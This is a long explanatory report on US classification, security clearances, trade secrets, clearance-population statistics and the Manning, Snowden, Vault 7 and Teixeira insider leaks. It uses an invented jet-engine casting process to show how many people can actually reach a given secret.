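# How well governments and firms can keep technical secrets

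## What a technical secret is and who is allowed to see it

A technical secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that its holder keeps from rivals to stay ahead of them. Governments hold such secrets about weapons, codes and sensors, and firms hold them about products, software and factory methods. Governments protect theirs mainly through classification, a system of official markings that governs who may read a document. Firms rely on contracts, locked rooms and trade secret law. Both have to share their secrets with some people, because engineers must know a design to build it. *Security Classification of Information*, a treatise in the online library of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), therefore says that classification "buys time". An adversary may eventually get the information by spying, through somebody's mistake, or by working it out in its own laboratories.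 People disagree about how long that takes, and much of the disagreement is over how many people can see the secret. AI laboratories now have the same problem with their training methods and models.

The United States publishes its secrecy rules in detail, and its vocabulary is the usual one in English. To see what the terms mean, suppose a firm that builds jet engines has found a better process for making turbine blades, the metal aerofoils behind the combustion chamber that hot gas spins to drive the engine. In the most advanced engines, that gas is hotter than the melting point of the blade's alloy, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal and run cooling passages through it. Blades made with the new process survive at higher temperatures. The Air Force and airlines want the engine, and a foreign engine maker wants the process.

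### Classified information and its levels

The rules come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces the text. The order is still in force, and *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, takes its definitions from it.

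An official can classify information under the order only if the government owns it, produced it, had somebody produce it, or controls it. So if the engine maker developed its process for airliners with its own money, no official can classify it, however useful it might be to a foreign air force. If the Air Force paid for the work, an official with the right authority can. The subject must also be on a fixed list, which includes weapons systems and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition. Nor may they classify basic research with no clear link to national security, so a university can publish on how nickel alloys crystallise. They can, however, classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not.

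An official classifies information at one of three levels: Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and in cases of significant doubt must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. If the official marks the casting process Secret, anyone who later copies or summarises it in a new report carries the marking over. This is called derivative classification, and the engineers who do it need no classifying authority of their own.

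A document's marking is a poor guide to its importance. In *Secrecy's End* (2021), a critique of the American secrecy system, the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway cites a congressional committee chairman's estimate that 50 to 90 percent of classified material carries the wrong label. She also quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, on a Top Secret email that wished him a merry Christmas. The estimate is loose, but it suggests that counting stolen documents is a poor way to measure losses. A thousand stolen pages marked Secret might contain nothing a rival could use, or they might contain the whole casting process.

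### Clearance and need to know

A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. It does not entitle its holder to read any particular document. According to *Security Clearance Process* (2023), from the research arm of Congress, the Congressional Research Service, a clearance makes a person eligible for access, but the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Under the executive order, a need to know means that somebody in government has determined that the person requires that specific information for an authorised function.

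A federal agency must sponsor a candidate for a security clearance, and individuals cannot apply on their own. The candidate is generally a US citizen, and the agency decides whether to grant the clearance based on a background investigation. Contractor employees go through the same process as civil servants and soldiers.

At the engine maker, a furnace engineer with a Secret clearance reads the temperature schedule for the casting process every day. A colleague who designs fuel pumps has the same clearance but may not read it. An agency sponsored a third employee's clearance for a contract that has since ended. That person is still eligible, which means cleared, but is not in access, a term for cleared people who have been briefed and currently work with classified material. The two groups differ considerably in size, so a writer can report a larger or smaller number depending on which group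 they count.

The President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance to see classified information. Agency heads can disclose it to uncleared people in an emergency, and can waive the need-to-know requirement for historians and former presidents.

Need to know is also only as strict as the people and machines that apply it. The executive order requires agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who qualifies, and also to have procedures that prevent unnecessary access. This was easier to manage when secrets were on paper. RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015) describes how offices numbered the copies of their most sensitive documents, locked them in safes, and could keep track of how many people had access to each one. If a numbered copy of the furnace schedule is in a safe, whoever holds the combination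 enforces the rule. When the schedule is on a shared drive, access depends on the drive's permissions, and the fuel-pump designer may be able to open the file without anyone having decided that she should.

### Compartments

When classification level and need to know don't restrict access to some information enough, officials put it in a compartment, a named subset of secret information open only to people on its access list. To get on the list, a person goes through a formal briefing, called indoctrination, and signs another nondisclosure agreement, according to the *Glossary of Security Terms and Definitions* (2008) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

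The United States has two kinds of compartment, which protect different kinds of information. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, as information that concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes. The firm's casting process would not be SCI, because it came from a foundry rather than from intelligence work, but a spy's report on how a foreign foundry casts its blades might well be.

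A special access program can cover the process itself. If the Air Force puts the new blades into an aircraft whose existence it wants to hide, the Secretary of Defense, one of a few officials with this power, can set up a program with its own access rules. The Secretary must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are insufficient. The number of people who ordinarily have access must be "reasonably small", and the department must review the program every year.

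Levels and compartments restrict access separately. Most compartmented information is Top Secret, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some special access programs seem to operate at the Secret level. An officer with a Top Secret clearance can therefore be barred from opening a Secret file on the blades that a foundry technician with a lower clearance reads daily.

### Trade secrets

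A firm that paid for its own process has to look elsewhere for protection, such as trade secret law. Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), treats almost any commercially valuable information as a trade secret, including designs, formulas, processes and computer code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and its value comes from the fact that others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The firm makes its casting process a trade secret by treating it as one, without any official having to mark it. The information need not be written down. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret* instruction, which federal judges in the western states can give to juries, facts that an employee has memorised may qualify.

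Government classification and trade secrecy differ most in who can punish a breach. An employee of the government or of a contractor who discloses classified information, even negligently, can lose the clearance and the job. Deliberate disclosure can bring prosecution, most often under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison, or life imprisonment or death for delivering defence information to a foreign government. Hathaway points out that the Act predates the classification system and that its main provisions cover information relating to the national defence without mentioning markings. Courts nonetheless accept the marking as sufficient evidence that the accused had reason to expect harm, and she found no defendant who had escaped by arguing that the document should never have been classified. A firm can dismiss the employee, write a bad reference or sue for damages,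 but only public prosecutors can seek a prison sentence, and they had no federal statute made for the purpose until the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

Trade secret protection also has gaps that classification does not. A trade secret owner has no claim against a rival who works out the process independently or reverse engineers it, for example by buying an engine and sawing a blade in half to study it, because the law considers both proper means. A process also stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known, whereas a classified document that appears in a newspaper remains classified until an official declassifies it.

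Despite these gaps, many firms prefer secrecy to a patent, which grants a monopoly for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. Hathaway describes a 2000 survey in which American manufacturers ranked patents as the least important protection for their innovations, and secrecy and being first to market as the most important. Secrecy mattered especially for processes. This makes sense for the blades, since the customer receives the blade but never sees the furnace. Firms that choose secrecy end up imitating the government. They restrict access to meetings and buildings, and they split up projects so that a departing employee knows only part of the project. According to one study she cites, too much of this stops people from sharing what they need to share to invent anything.

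A process can be both classified and a trade secret under the two definitions. If the Air Force paid for part of the work, a thief could be subject to both sets of laws.

### Three ways a secret ends

An owner can give up a secret on purpose by declassifying or patenting it. Otherwise, the secret ends when someone leaks it publicly, compromises it covertly or discovers it independently.

After a public leak, anyone can read the secret, and the owner knows it has leaked. If somebody posts the furnace schedule on a website, every engine maker can have it by that evening. But the firm can respond by speeding up work on its next process or by pursuing the leaker, and the Air Force can plan for its rivals to have better engines.

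In a covert compromise, an adversary obtains the secret and the owner may not know. For example, a technician sells the same schedule to a foreign intelligence service, which has every reason to keep quiet. The firm keeps locking the safe, and the Air Force keeps assuming a lead it may no longer have. This is the worse outcome in at least one respect, because nobody adjusts to the loss.

Independent discovery happens when a rival finds the same thing through its own work. It usually breaks no law, and better security cannot prevent it. FAS observes that countries tend to spend money on the same promising technologies, and so may make similar discoveries at about the same time. FAS therefore treats the time a rival needs for independent discovery as the longest that classification can protect a secret, even with perfect security.

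The owner of a secret may be unable to tell covert compromise from independent discovery. If a foreign engine starts to run hotter, the firm has to guess whether the other side stole the process or worked it out. Tallies of known losses include public leaks, but they include covert compromises only when somebody catches the spy. They therefore probably understate covert compromises, by an amount that nobody outside the spying service can measure.

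A secret can also be partly lost, because it may reach only some people or only part of it may get out. The technician's buyer has the schedule, but the firm's commercial competitors and other governments do not, so the firm still gains from guarding it. A competitor that discovers the process independently will probably keep it as a trade secret too, so that only the two firms know it. Even if one document leaks publicly, most of the process may remain secret.

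### Four forms of technical secret

The parts of a secret differ in how they leak and what damage the leak does, so it helps to sort them by form.

The simplest technical secret is the fact that something is possible, such as that a blade can survive at a new temperature. It can be passed on in one sentence, and a rival who hears it can stop wondering whether to try and start working out how. Such facts are hard to keep secret once anyone uses the technology. When a weapon goes into service, FAS notes, an adversary can usually observe the hardware and what it can do, and infer other classified details from that. For this reason, officials can mark some information in advance for declassification on deployment. A firm selling to airlines has an even harder time keeping the secret, because it has to advertise the fact.

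A design describes the finished object, including the blade's shape, its alloy and the route of its cooling passages. It can leave the firm as a drawing or inside any engine the firm sells. A competitor can cut open an engine it has bought, analyze the parts in a laboratory and recover much of the design without breaking trade secret law. The Air Force's engines are not on the open market, but one may still crash in a hostile country.

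The manufacturing recipe is the order of steps that produces the object. For a cast blade, it includes the mould material, the pouring temperature, the cooling rate and the tests that separate good blades from scrap. A rival can learn much less about the recipe than about the design by examining a finished blade, so getting the recipe usually takes an insider, an intrusion or years of trial and error. Even a complete written recipe may leave out tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that documents do not convey.

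The last form is a file that works as soon as it is copied. The firm drills cooling holes with a laser that runs on a control program, and a thief with the same model of laser can load the program and drill the same holes without understanding it. The original stays where it was, so the staff find nothing missing. Most software is like this, and so are model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model.

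One project usually contains all four, and a different group of people has access to each. The firm's sales staff know what temperature the blades can withstand. Machinists and inspectors see the drawings, and perhaps only the furnace team knows the full schedule. The drilling program is stored on a server, so system administrators who have no part in making the blades can also copy it.

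## How many people hold clearances and how many can see a given secret

In October 2019, about 4.2 million people were eligible to see American classified information, and about 2.9 million of them had access to some of it. Far fewer can read any particular file, though people who argue about secrecy often quote totals like these as if millions could. The government rarely publishes how many people can read a given secret, and even the official access list can leave out people who are able to open the file.

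### The official counts

For decades nobody knew exactly how many people held clearances. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated 3.2 million for 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The 2009 estimate left out some intelligence staff. In December 2010, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told a House subcommittee that the office could check whether any one person had a clearance but could not give a precise total, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Congress had already required the President to report every year how many government employees and contractors hold a clearance at each level, under the U.S. Code's *Reports on security clearances*.

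ODNI's first count of clearance holders was 4.2 million for 2010. A year later it revised that figure to 4.7 million. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first report had counted people with access to classified information, while the second counted everyone eligible for it. The first report probably also defined access loosely, since ODNI later put the number of people with access in 2012 at only 3.1 million.

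ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the first to list the two groups separately. The table combines its figures with those in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* and *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

| On 1 October | Eligible | In access | Eligible for Top Secret | Top Secret share of eligible |
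|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4,917,751 | 3,119,041 | 1,409,969 | 29% |
| 2013 | 5,150,379 | 3,091,977 | 1,529,788 | 30% |
| 2016 | 4,080,728 | 2,840,053 | 1,329,600 | 33% |
| 2017 | 4,030,625 | 2,831,941 | 1,309,793 | 32% |
| 2018 | 4,074,815 | 2,872,234 | 1,327,889 | 33% |
| 2019 | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,384,060 | 33% |

The number of people eligible for access to classified information fell by 1.1 million between 2013 and 2017, but the number who actually had access fell by only 260,000, or about 8 percent. Most of the people who dropped out of the eligible count were therefore not working with classified material. ODNI attributed the last year of the decline to the Defense Department cleaning up its data and to agencies checking whether people still needed their clearances, as it had told them to do in October 2013.

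The counts cover all three classification levels and include civil servants, soldiers and contractors. They also include people with the Energy Department's own clearances, called Q and L. They leave out officials who need no clearance, such as members of Congress, and staff of allied governments with whom the United States shares some secrets.

More people are eligible to see classified information than have access to it, for two main reasons. The armed forces clear some people who will see any only if they suddenly need it. Others have left a cleared job but remain eligible until the clearance expires or has gone unused for two years, as Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, points out. In 2019, nine in ten of the people eligible for Top Secret had access, compared with about six in ten of those eligible only for Secret or Confidential.

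People who leave cleared jobs still remember what they read there, but the total number of people eligible for access no longer includes them once their eligibility lapses. The total therefore understates how many people have ever read a secret, although it overstates how many can read one today.

### Figures since 2019

ClearanceJobs (2022) reported in August 2022 that ODNI had not released a total for any year after 2019. Later official figures come from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of agencies that oversees changes to the vetting system, and cover only the Defense Department. According to *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY23 Q4* (Performance Accountability Council, 2023), the department had 5.17 million eligible people, of whom 2.44 million were in access. ClearanceJobs put the eligible population at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, with more than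 3 million of them not in access.

The Performance Accountability Council's newest *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, covers the department except for four of its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The council attributes the continuing growth to a hiring surge in the military and federal law enforcement. It also says the figures include people who have left but are still eligible.

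The council and ODNI must have counted differently, so their figures can't be read as one series. For fiscal 2019, the council gives 1.54 million people in the Defense Department alone who were eligible but not in access, more than the 1.29 million ODNI gives for the whole government at the end of that year. The council's figure for this group jumped from 1.33 million in fiscal 2020 to 2.37 million in fiscal 2021. The council gives no reason, but a change in record-keeping seems more likely than a million extra people in one year.

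The underlying records are also poor. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 28 statistics on the size of the cleared population at seven agencies in the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete. ODNI's form has two places to enter the number of people with a clearance, and five of the seven agencies had entered different numbers in them. The seven agencies were not a random sample, and ODNI compiled its 2019 total differently, from three databases with the duplicates removed. GAO's findings therefore do not show that the 2019 total is badly wrong, but they are reason to doubt its last few digits.

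### From all cleared people to one secret

ODNI's totals are broken down only by classification level, so they do not show how many people can use a particular network, belong to a particular compartment or know a particular secret. To see how the numbers might shrink, suppose the Air Force has classified the engine maker's casting process as Secret and put it in a special access program. All the numbers in this example except the first are invented.

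About 2.95 million people had access to classified information in 2019. Some were cleared only for Confidential material, so the number cleared to read a Secret document was somewhat lower. The program keeps its documents on a network with 300,000 users, so most cleared people, such as a clerk at an embassy, have no account and are excluded before anyone considers their need to know.

The program's access list has 1,500 people on it, including pilots, mechanics, Air Force buyers and the engine maker's staff. Most of them know that the blades survive at a higher temperature, and the mechanics can see the blades' shape. Only 60 people need the furnace schedule for their work, and the others never open it.

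Even those 60 may not all know the whole process. One engineer understands the mould, another the cooling rate, and a third the tests for finding bad blades. Perhaps eight people could explain every step. A spy who recruited one of the other 52 would get only part of the process, unless that person could also copy the other engineers' files.

If the schedule were not in a special access program and somebody saved it in a folder open to everyone on the network, 300,000 people could read it, though it would still be marked Secret. So one document can have thousands of times as many potential readers as another with the same marking. How many people can see a particular secret depends on where its copies are and who can open them, and the national total gives little indication of either.

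### People missing from the access list

An access list names the people approved to see a secret. Others can often get the same information because they run the systems or make the parts.

System administrators are the clearest example of people who can see a secret without being on its access list. They create accounts, repair servers and move files, and on many systems they can open any file or give themselves permission to do so. Edward Snowden, who copied a large archive from the NSA, was an administrator. Encryption can help if only the people on the list hold the keys, because an administrator can then copy a file but not read it. But this fails if the administrator also controls the computers on which those people decrypt their files.

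ODNI's totals include contractors, who in 2019 made up about a third of everyone in access and 38 percent of those in access at the Top Secret level. The government's list for an individual secret can leave some of them out. The Air Force knows which of the engine maker's employees it briefed, but it may not know whose accounts can open the folder on the firm's own servers. If the firm had developed the process with its own money, the government would have no list at all.

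Suppliers learn parts of a process from what they provide. The company that makes the moulds knows their material and dimensions, and the company that services the drilling laser may see the control program. The engine maker usually has a confidentiality agreement with each supplier. From these agreements it knows which companies have the information, but not necessarily which of their employees or subcontractors have seen it.

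Backups widen access. Most organisations regularly copy their servers and store the copies elsewhere, so that a fire or a failed disk does not destroy their work. Whoever runs the backup system may be able to restore a file without opening the original. Backups also preserve old mistakes. If the firm finds the furnace schedule in an open folder and moves it, last month's backup still contains the schedule, perhaps with its old permissions.

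### Permitted, possible and actual access

Saying that an engineer "has access" to a file might mean that the rules allow her to read it, that she could open it, or that she has opened it. Clearer terms for these are permitted, possible and actual access.

Permitted access to a file covers everyone who meets the formal conditions for reading it. Possible access covers everyone whose accounts, keys or safe combinations would open it, whether or not they are permitted to read it. Actual access covers everyone who has seen its contents.

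In the invented example, 60 people have permitted access to the furnace schedule. Five of them are new and do not have accounts yet, so only 55 can open it. Fifteen administrators can also open it, and so can 200 fuel-pump designers because somebody set the folder's permissions wrongly. Possible access is therefore 270. The server's log shows that 40 engineers and one administrator, who was fixing a fault, have opened the file, so actual access is at least 41. It could be higher, because the log does not record who read a printed copy or heard the details in conversation.

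Any of the 270 could leak the schedule tomorrow. The designers have no reason to open the folder today, but one of them might if a foreign intelligence service offered her money. An investigator who has caught a spy needs to know what that person opened. The 60 matter mainly to an auditor checking whether the rules are sensible and the system follows them.

Organisations know permitted access best, because they have to record it. To count possible access, they must check the permissions on every copy of the file, including copies in backups and on suppliers' computers. ODNI's "in access" figure is even less useful for counting who can see a given secret, because it does not show what any of the people it counts can open.

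### Whether overclassification widens access

Critics of the classification system argue that classifying too much material makes the important secrets less safe. *How Overclassification Makes Secrets Less Likely To Remain Secret*, a post on the technology policy blog Techdirt, argues that an office that classifies routine paperwork needs cleared people for routine jobs such as packing and shipping, and each one is another person who might leak something. The post offers no data, and it repeats a claim that nearly 4 million people held Top Secret clearances, when ODNI counted about 1.5 million.

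The first step of the argument is sound. A shipping clerk who handles only boxes wrongly marked Secret needs a clearance only because of the error. Hathaway's sources suggest that wrong markings are common. The official counts don't show how many of the 2.9 million people with access to classified information are cleared for this reason, because ODNI does not record why each job requires a clearance.

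The size of the cleared population also depends on things other than overclassification. The eligible total fell by more than a fifth from 2013 to 2017, and ODNI credited reviews and better data rather than any drop in the amount of classified material. The council attributes the recent growth to military and police hiring. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the cleared population may have been larger at times during the Cold War, when the armed forces were bigger. Overclassification probably adds to the total, but a country with a large military would have many cleared people even if every document were classified correctly.

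A larger cleared population also does not necessarily mean that more people can read a particular secret. The shipping clerk's clearance does not put her on the casting program's access list. But if the furnace schedule is on a shared network and her job gives her an account there, the decision to classify her paperwork has increased possible access to the schedule. It has also reduced access to the paperwork itself, since fewer people can read a packing list marked Secret than an unmarked one.

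Agencies can reduce the risk by classifying less, so that fewer jobs need a clearance, or by restricting permissions more tightly, so that a clearance opens fewer files. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that people generally welcome reductions in clearances because they save money and reduce the vulnerabilities that come with cleared staff. The number of people with clearances fell by 1.1 million from 2013 to 2017. But most of the decline was among people who had no access to classified information, so it probably improved security much less than one would expect from its size.

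The claim that overclassification weakens respect for the rules is harder to test. The reasoning is that people stop heeding markings that are usually unwarranted. An employee who sees "Secret" on the holiday schedule every year may be less careful with a furnace schedule marked the same way. This is plausible, but some employees may follow the rules out of fear for their jobs, whatever they think of the markings. A proper test would compare security violations in offices that overclassify a lot with violations in similar offices that don't. It would also have to adjust for how much classified paper each office holds, since more paper means more chances to mishandle it.

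## How single insiders copied whole archives

Between 2010 and 2023, insiders at the Army, the NSA, the CIA and the Air National Guard took classified files out of their workplaces, and many of the files ended up on the internet. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises. Chelsea Manning at the Army, Edward Snowden at the NSA and a CIA employee each carried out a mass disclosure, meaning that one insider copied and released a large archive. Jack Teixeira of the Air National Guard instead posted documents he had selected himself. None of the four organisations discovered the loss through its own monitoring.

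### Chelsea Manning, 2010

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst with a brigade in eastern Baghdad. She served under the name Bradley and announced in August 2013 that she was Chelsea. The most detailed account of her copying is her own statement to the judge at her court-martial, Manning (2013), *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*. The journalist Alexa O'Brien transcribed the hearing. O'Brien (2013), *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry, 2/28/13*, records that Manning pleaded guilty to ten offences and not guilty to 12 others. Manning had little reason to invent copying that she was admitting to, though she may have shaded her motives.

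Manning worked with the short reports that units filed after a firefight or a roadside bomb. The military kept these reports in two databases, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan, which thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used. She had "unlimited access" to both. Her superiors expected her to look "anywhere and everywhere for information", so she was using the databases as the Army intended.

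Chelsea Manning's job clearly required the reports from around Baghdad, but her need for the Afghan ones is less clear. Her brigade had prepared to go to Afghanistan, and when the Army sent it to Iraq instead, she removed the Afghan reports from a tracking tool she was building. In Baghdad she still copied the whole Afghan database.

She began copying reports as backups, which her training had taught her to keep, because the section's laptops crashed often and the network was slow. At first she saved only reports from in or near her brigade's area. Around the end of 2009 she decided it would be easier to save everything, and exported the reports a month at a time while she did other work. Each database took about a week. All the incident reports fitted on one rewritable disc, which she labelled and kept in the open so that anyone in the section could use it when the network failed. The World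 Socialist Web Site (2013), a partisan outlet that covered the hearing, reported that she went home on leave with the reports saved on her computer.

She also copied diplomatic cables, the messages that embassies send to Washington. In Alexa O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Article 39(a) Session, 06/07/12*, the witness Marguerite Coffey confirmed that the leaked cables came from a feed called Net-Centric Diplomacy. It carried cables that the State Department had tagged for sharing outside the department, so an analyst in Baghdad could read what embassies everywhere were reporting. One of the first things Manning sent to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, was a cable from Reykjavik.

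WikiLeaks eventually published about 250,000 cables, 390,000 reports from Iraq and 75,000 of the roughly 90,000 Afghan reports. Manning also released a video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Army arrested her in May 2010, about five months after she began copying files, because a stranger she had confided in online reported her.

Manning told the court that the incident reports lost most of their sensitivity within two or three days and stayed classified only because they were on a classified network. This argument helped her defence, and the names of local informants can stay dangerous to reveal for years. But it also fits the complaints about overclassification and helps to explain why nobody thought a disc full of the reports needed to be locked up. A military judge convicted her of most of the charges, though not of aiding the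 enemy, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

### Edward Snowden, 2012 to 2013

Snowden worked at the NSA's centre in Hawaii as a contractor, first for Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton. The longest official account of what he did there, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), is hostile to him. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. A critic writing for Common Dreams (2016) called the published summary "aggressively dishonest" and complained that two years of work had produced 36 pages that nobody outside government could read. The committee released a redacted version three months later. The report's judgements of Snowden's character deserve the most suspicion, but its account of the copying is probably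 more reliable because it rests largely on the NSA's own forensic work.

As a systems administrator, Snowden needed wide access because he moved large batches of files between internal servers. In July 2012 he started using that access to collect files in bulk. He first copied internal web pages belonging to the NSA and other agencies, using ordinary download programs that the NSA kept on its network for administrators. Then he searched his colleagues' personal network drives, which he could open with his administrator rights but did not need for his job. The committee also found that he had asked several colleagues for their login credentials to reach files he could not open himself, and that one of those colleagues later lost his clearance. Snowden has denied tricking co-workers out of their passwords.

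Edward Snowden used removable media to get NSA files out of the building. In August 2012 he requested a type of desk computer that NSA Hawaii was using while it changed over to new equipment. The request needed no special approval, and the computer's set-up left a gap in the controls that let him move files onto removable media. When he joined Booz Allen in the spring of 2013, he could read more documents, but his new desk had no such computer, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to copy them.

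A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal storage was far fuller than other people's and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that matched his duties. His traffic set off no alert, because moving large amounts of data was his job. He flew to Hong Kong on 19 May 2013, after telling his supervisor he needed medical leave. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story appeared and almost eleven months after he began copying.

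The committee said that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones. That figure is an official assessment, and James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said in 2014 that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials had first feared. By August 2016, news organisations had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the documents, less than a tenth of one percent. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million in case an adversary had them, though whether Russia or China did is disputed. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset and had no plans to assess documents that had not appeared in the press. The damage estimates therefore cover very different numbers of files.

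The committee also found that the NSA missed warnings about Snowden. The NSA checked a shared clearance database before hiring him in 2009, about three weeks before an entry, blacked out in the published report, was added to his record. Because of that entry, the CIA refused him access to its information in 2010, when Dell tried to move him to a job there. The NSA, whose files he was about to handle, had received no alert. Investigators in a later background check never contacted his CIA supervisors, and the only character references they obtained were from his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had named himself.

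### What the NSA fixed afterwards

After the first stories appeared in June 2013, the NSA drew up 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. Its director wanted them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34.

In August 2016 the Defense Department inspector general reported on seven of the 40 measures. The auditors chose ones that dealt with privileged users, such as administrators, who have more rights on a system than ordinary staff. They thought these measures mattered most for stopping another insider.

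| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create a new system of administrator levels with limited rights | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove rights from those who did not need them | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Use technology to monitor privileged users | Not done effectively |
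| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The two completed measures mainly involved writing policy and counting people. The three that the NSA had not carried out effectively would have hindered Snowden the most. The auditors also found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. They blamed the lack of an overall strategy, which left the agency with no clear way to tell whether a measure was complete.

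The auditors picked the riskiest measures, so their findings are weak evidence about the other 33. The NSA may well have been right that it had finished 34 of the 40 and still have been vulnerable to another leak like Snowden's. The agency agreed with all the recommendations, but the inspector general thought its response left gaps, including administrators who would still not have to use a two-stage login. The Pentagon later released a redacted copy of the audit under the Freedom of Information Act (Government Executive, 2017), but the House Intelligence Committee's review had already made the main findings public.

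The House Intelligence Committee thought fairly simple controls would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden took, or stopped him altogether. It named automatically detecting misused download programs, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it, and requiring two people for any transfer to such media. Congress pressed for reforms including a two-person rule for the most powerful administrators, continuous checks on cleared staff, and faster updates to the clearance database. It also told the NSA to plan to finish its network improvements by the end of 2018.

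### Vault 7, 2016 to 2017

The CIA had seen insiders copy archives at the Army and the NSA, but in the spring of 2016 one of its own employees copied a large part of the files of the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds the agency's hacking tools. WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the material, which it called Vault 7.

The main inquiry, the *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), was written by the CIA's own investigators. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says that prosecutors later used a redacted excerpt as evidence in court, and that Wyden obtained it from the Justice Department and published it. The excerpt does not name the employee, but in 2022 a federal jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former software developer at the centre, of the theft. Prosecutors said that Schulte had regained administrator rights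 after managers withdrew them, copied backup files and deleted logs. Developers needed the network to write the tools, but no one developer needed all of it.

The task force estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data was taken, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of Microsoft Word. The range is so wide because the network did not record what its users did. Investigators had to work out what had been taken partly from what WikiLeaks published. TechTarget counted nearly 9,000 documents and files in the leak, and by October 2017 WikiLeaks had published fuller descriptions of 35 tools.

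The CIA did not realise for about a year that anyone had taken the files. It found out from WikiLeaks, and the task force conceded that the agency might never have known if the thief had passed them quietly to a foreign state.

Some of the network's security failings were basic. Users shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented. Yet the network had passed its security certification and met every requirement the CIA had set for it. The agency had protected its main office network much better, but it let individual units run separate "mission" systems and largely police their own security. No single official was responsible for the security of all these systems.

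The CIA investigators also found that the medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices had not always shared what they knew about troubling employees, so each office might hold part of a warning that nobody put together. Something similar had happened with Snowden's record in the shared database.

### Jack Teixeira, 2022 to 2023

Teixeira was an airman first class in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance because he helped maintain the computer networks that carried intelligence. His job did not require him to read the intelligence, but he read it and shared it with other users of Discord, a chat service popular with video game players.

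Teixeira copied documents without a bulk-download program. He typed out some of what he read, and later took printed documents home and photographed them. According to court papers, he opened hundreds of classified documents that he didn't need for his work. The Air Force accused him of sharing more than 40 images, according to The Washington Times (2023), and most of the material concerned the war in Ukraine. So he published a much larger share of what he had seen than Snowden's recipients did of what they had received, but far less material in total.

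Jack Teixeira's disclosures began in 2022, but the government learned of them only in April 2023, after the images had spread from a small chat group to larger ones. The FBI arrested him within days. The system had logged what he opened all along, and those records helped confirm the case.

Prosecutors' filings describe supervisors telling Jack Teixeira in September 2022 to stop taking notes on classified intelligence, and in October to stop digging into it. Early in 2023 a superior saw him looking at it again. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reported that the Air Force inspector general found at least four security incidents that members of his unit had not handled properly. The investigators held Teixeira alone responsible for the leak but concluded that poor supervision had enabled it. They also found that his supervisors had not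 known he was posting the material.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. Some, including the wing commander, lost their positions. According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023), the Guard also took the intelligence group off its mission, and the Air Force gave the work to other units. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

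### Why one person could reach so much

Single insiders could copy whole archives partly because agencies shared more information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that agencies had kept relevant information from each other. In 2004 it urged the government to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". Officials had good reasons to agree, since an analyst can't connect two reports if she may see only one of them. The State Department's feed of cables, for example, let soldiers in Baghdad read what diplomats had written for Washington.

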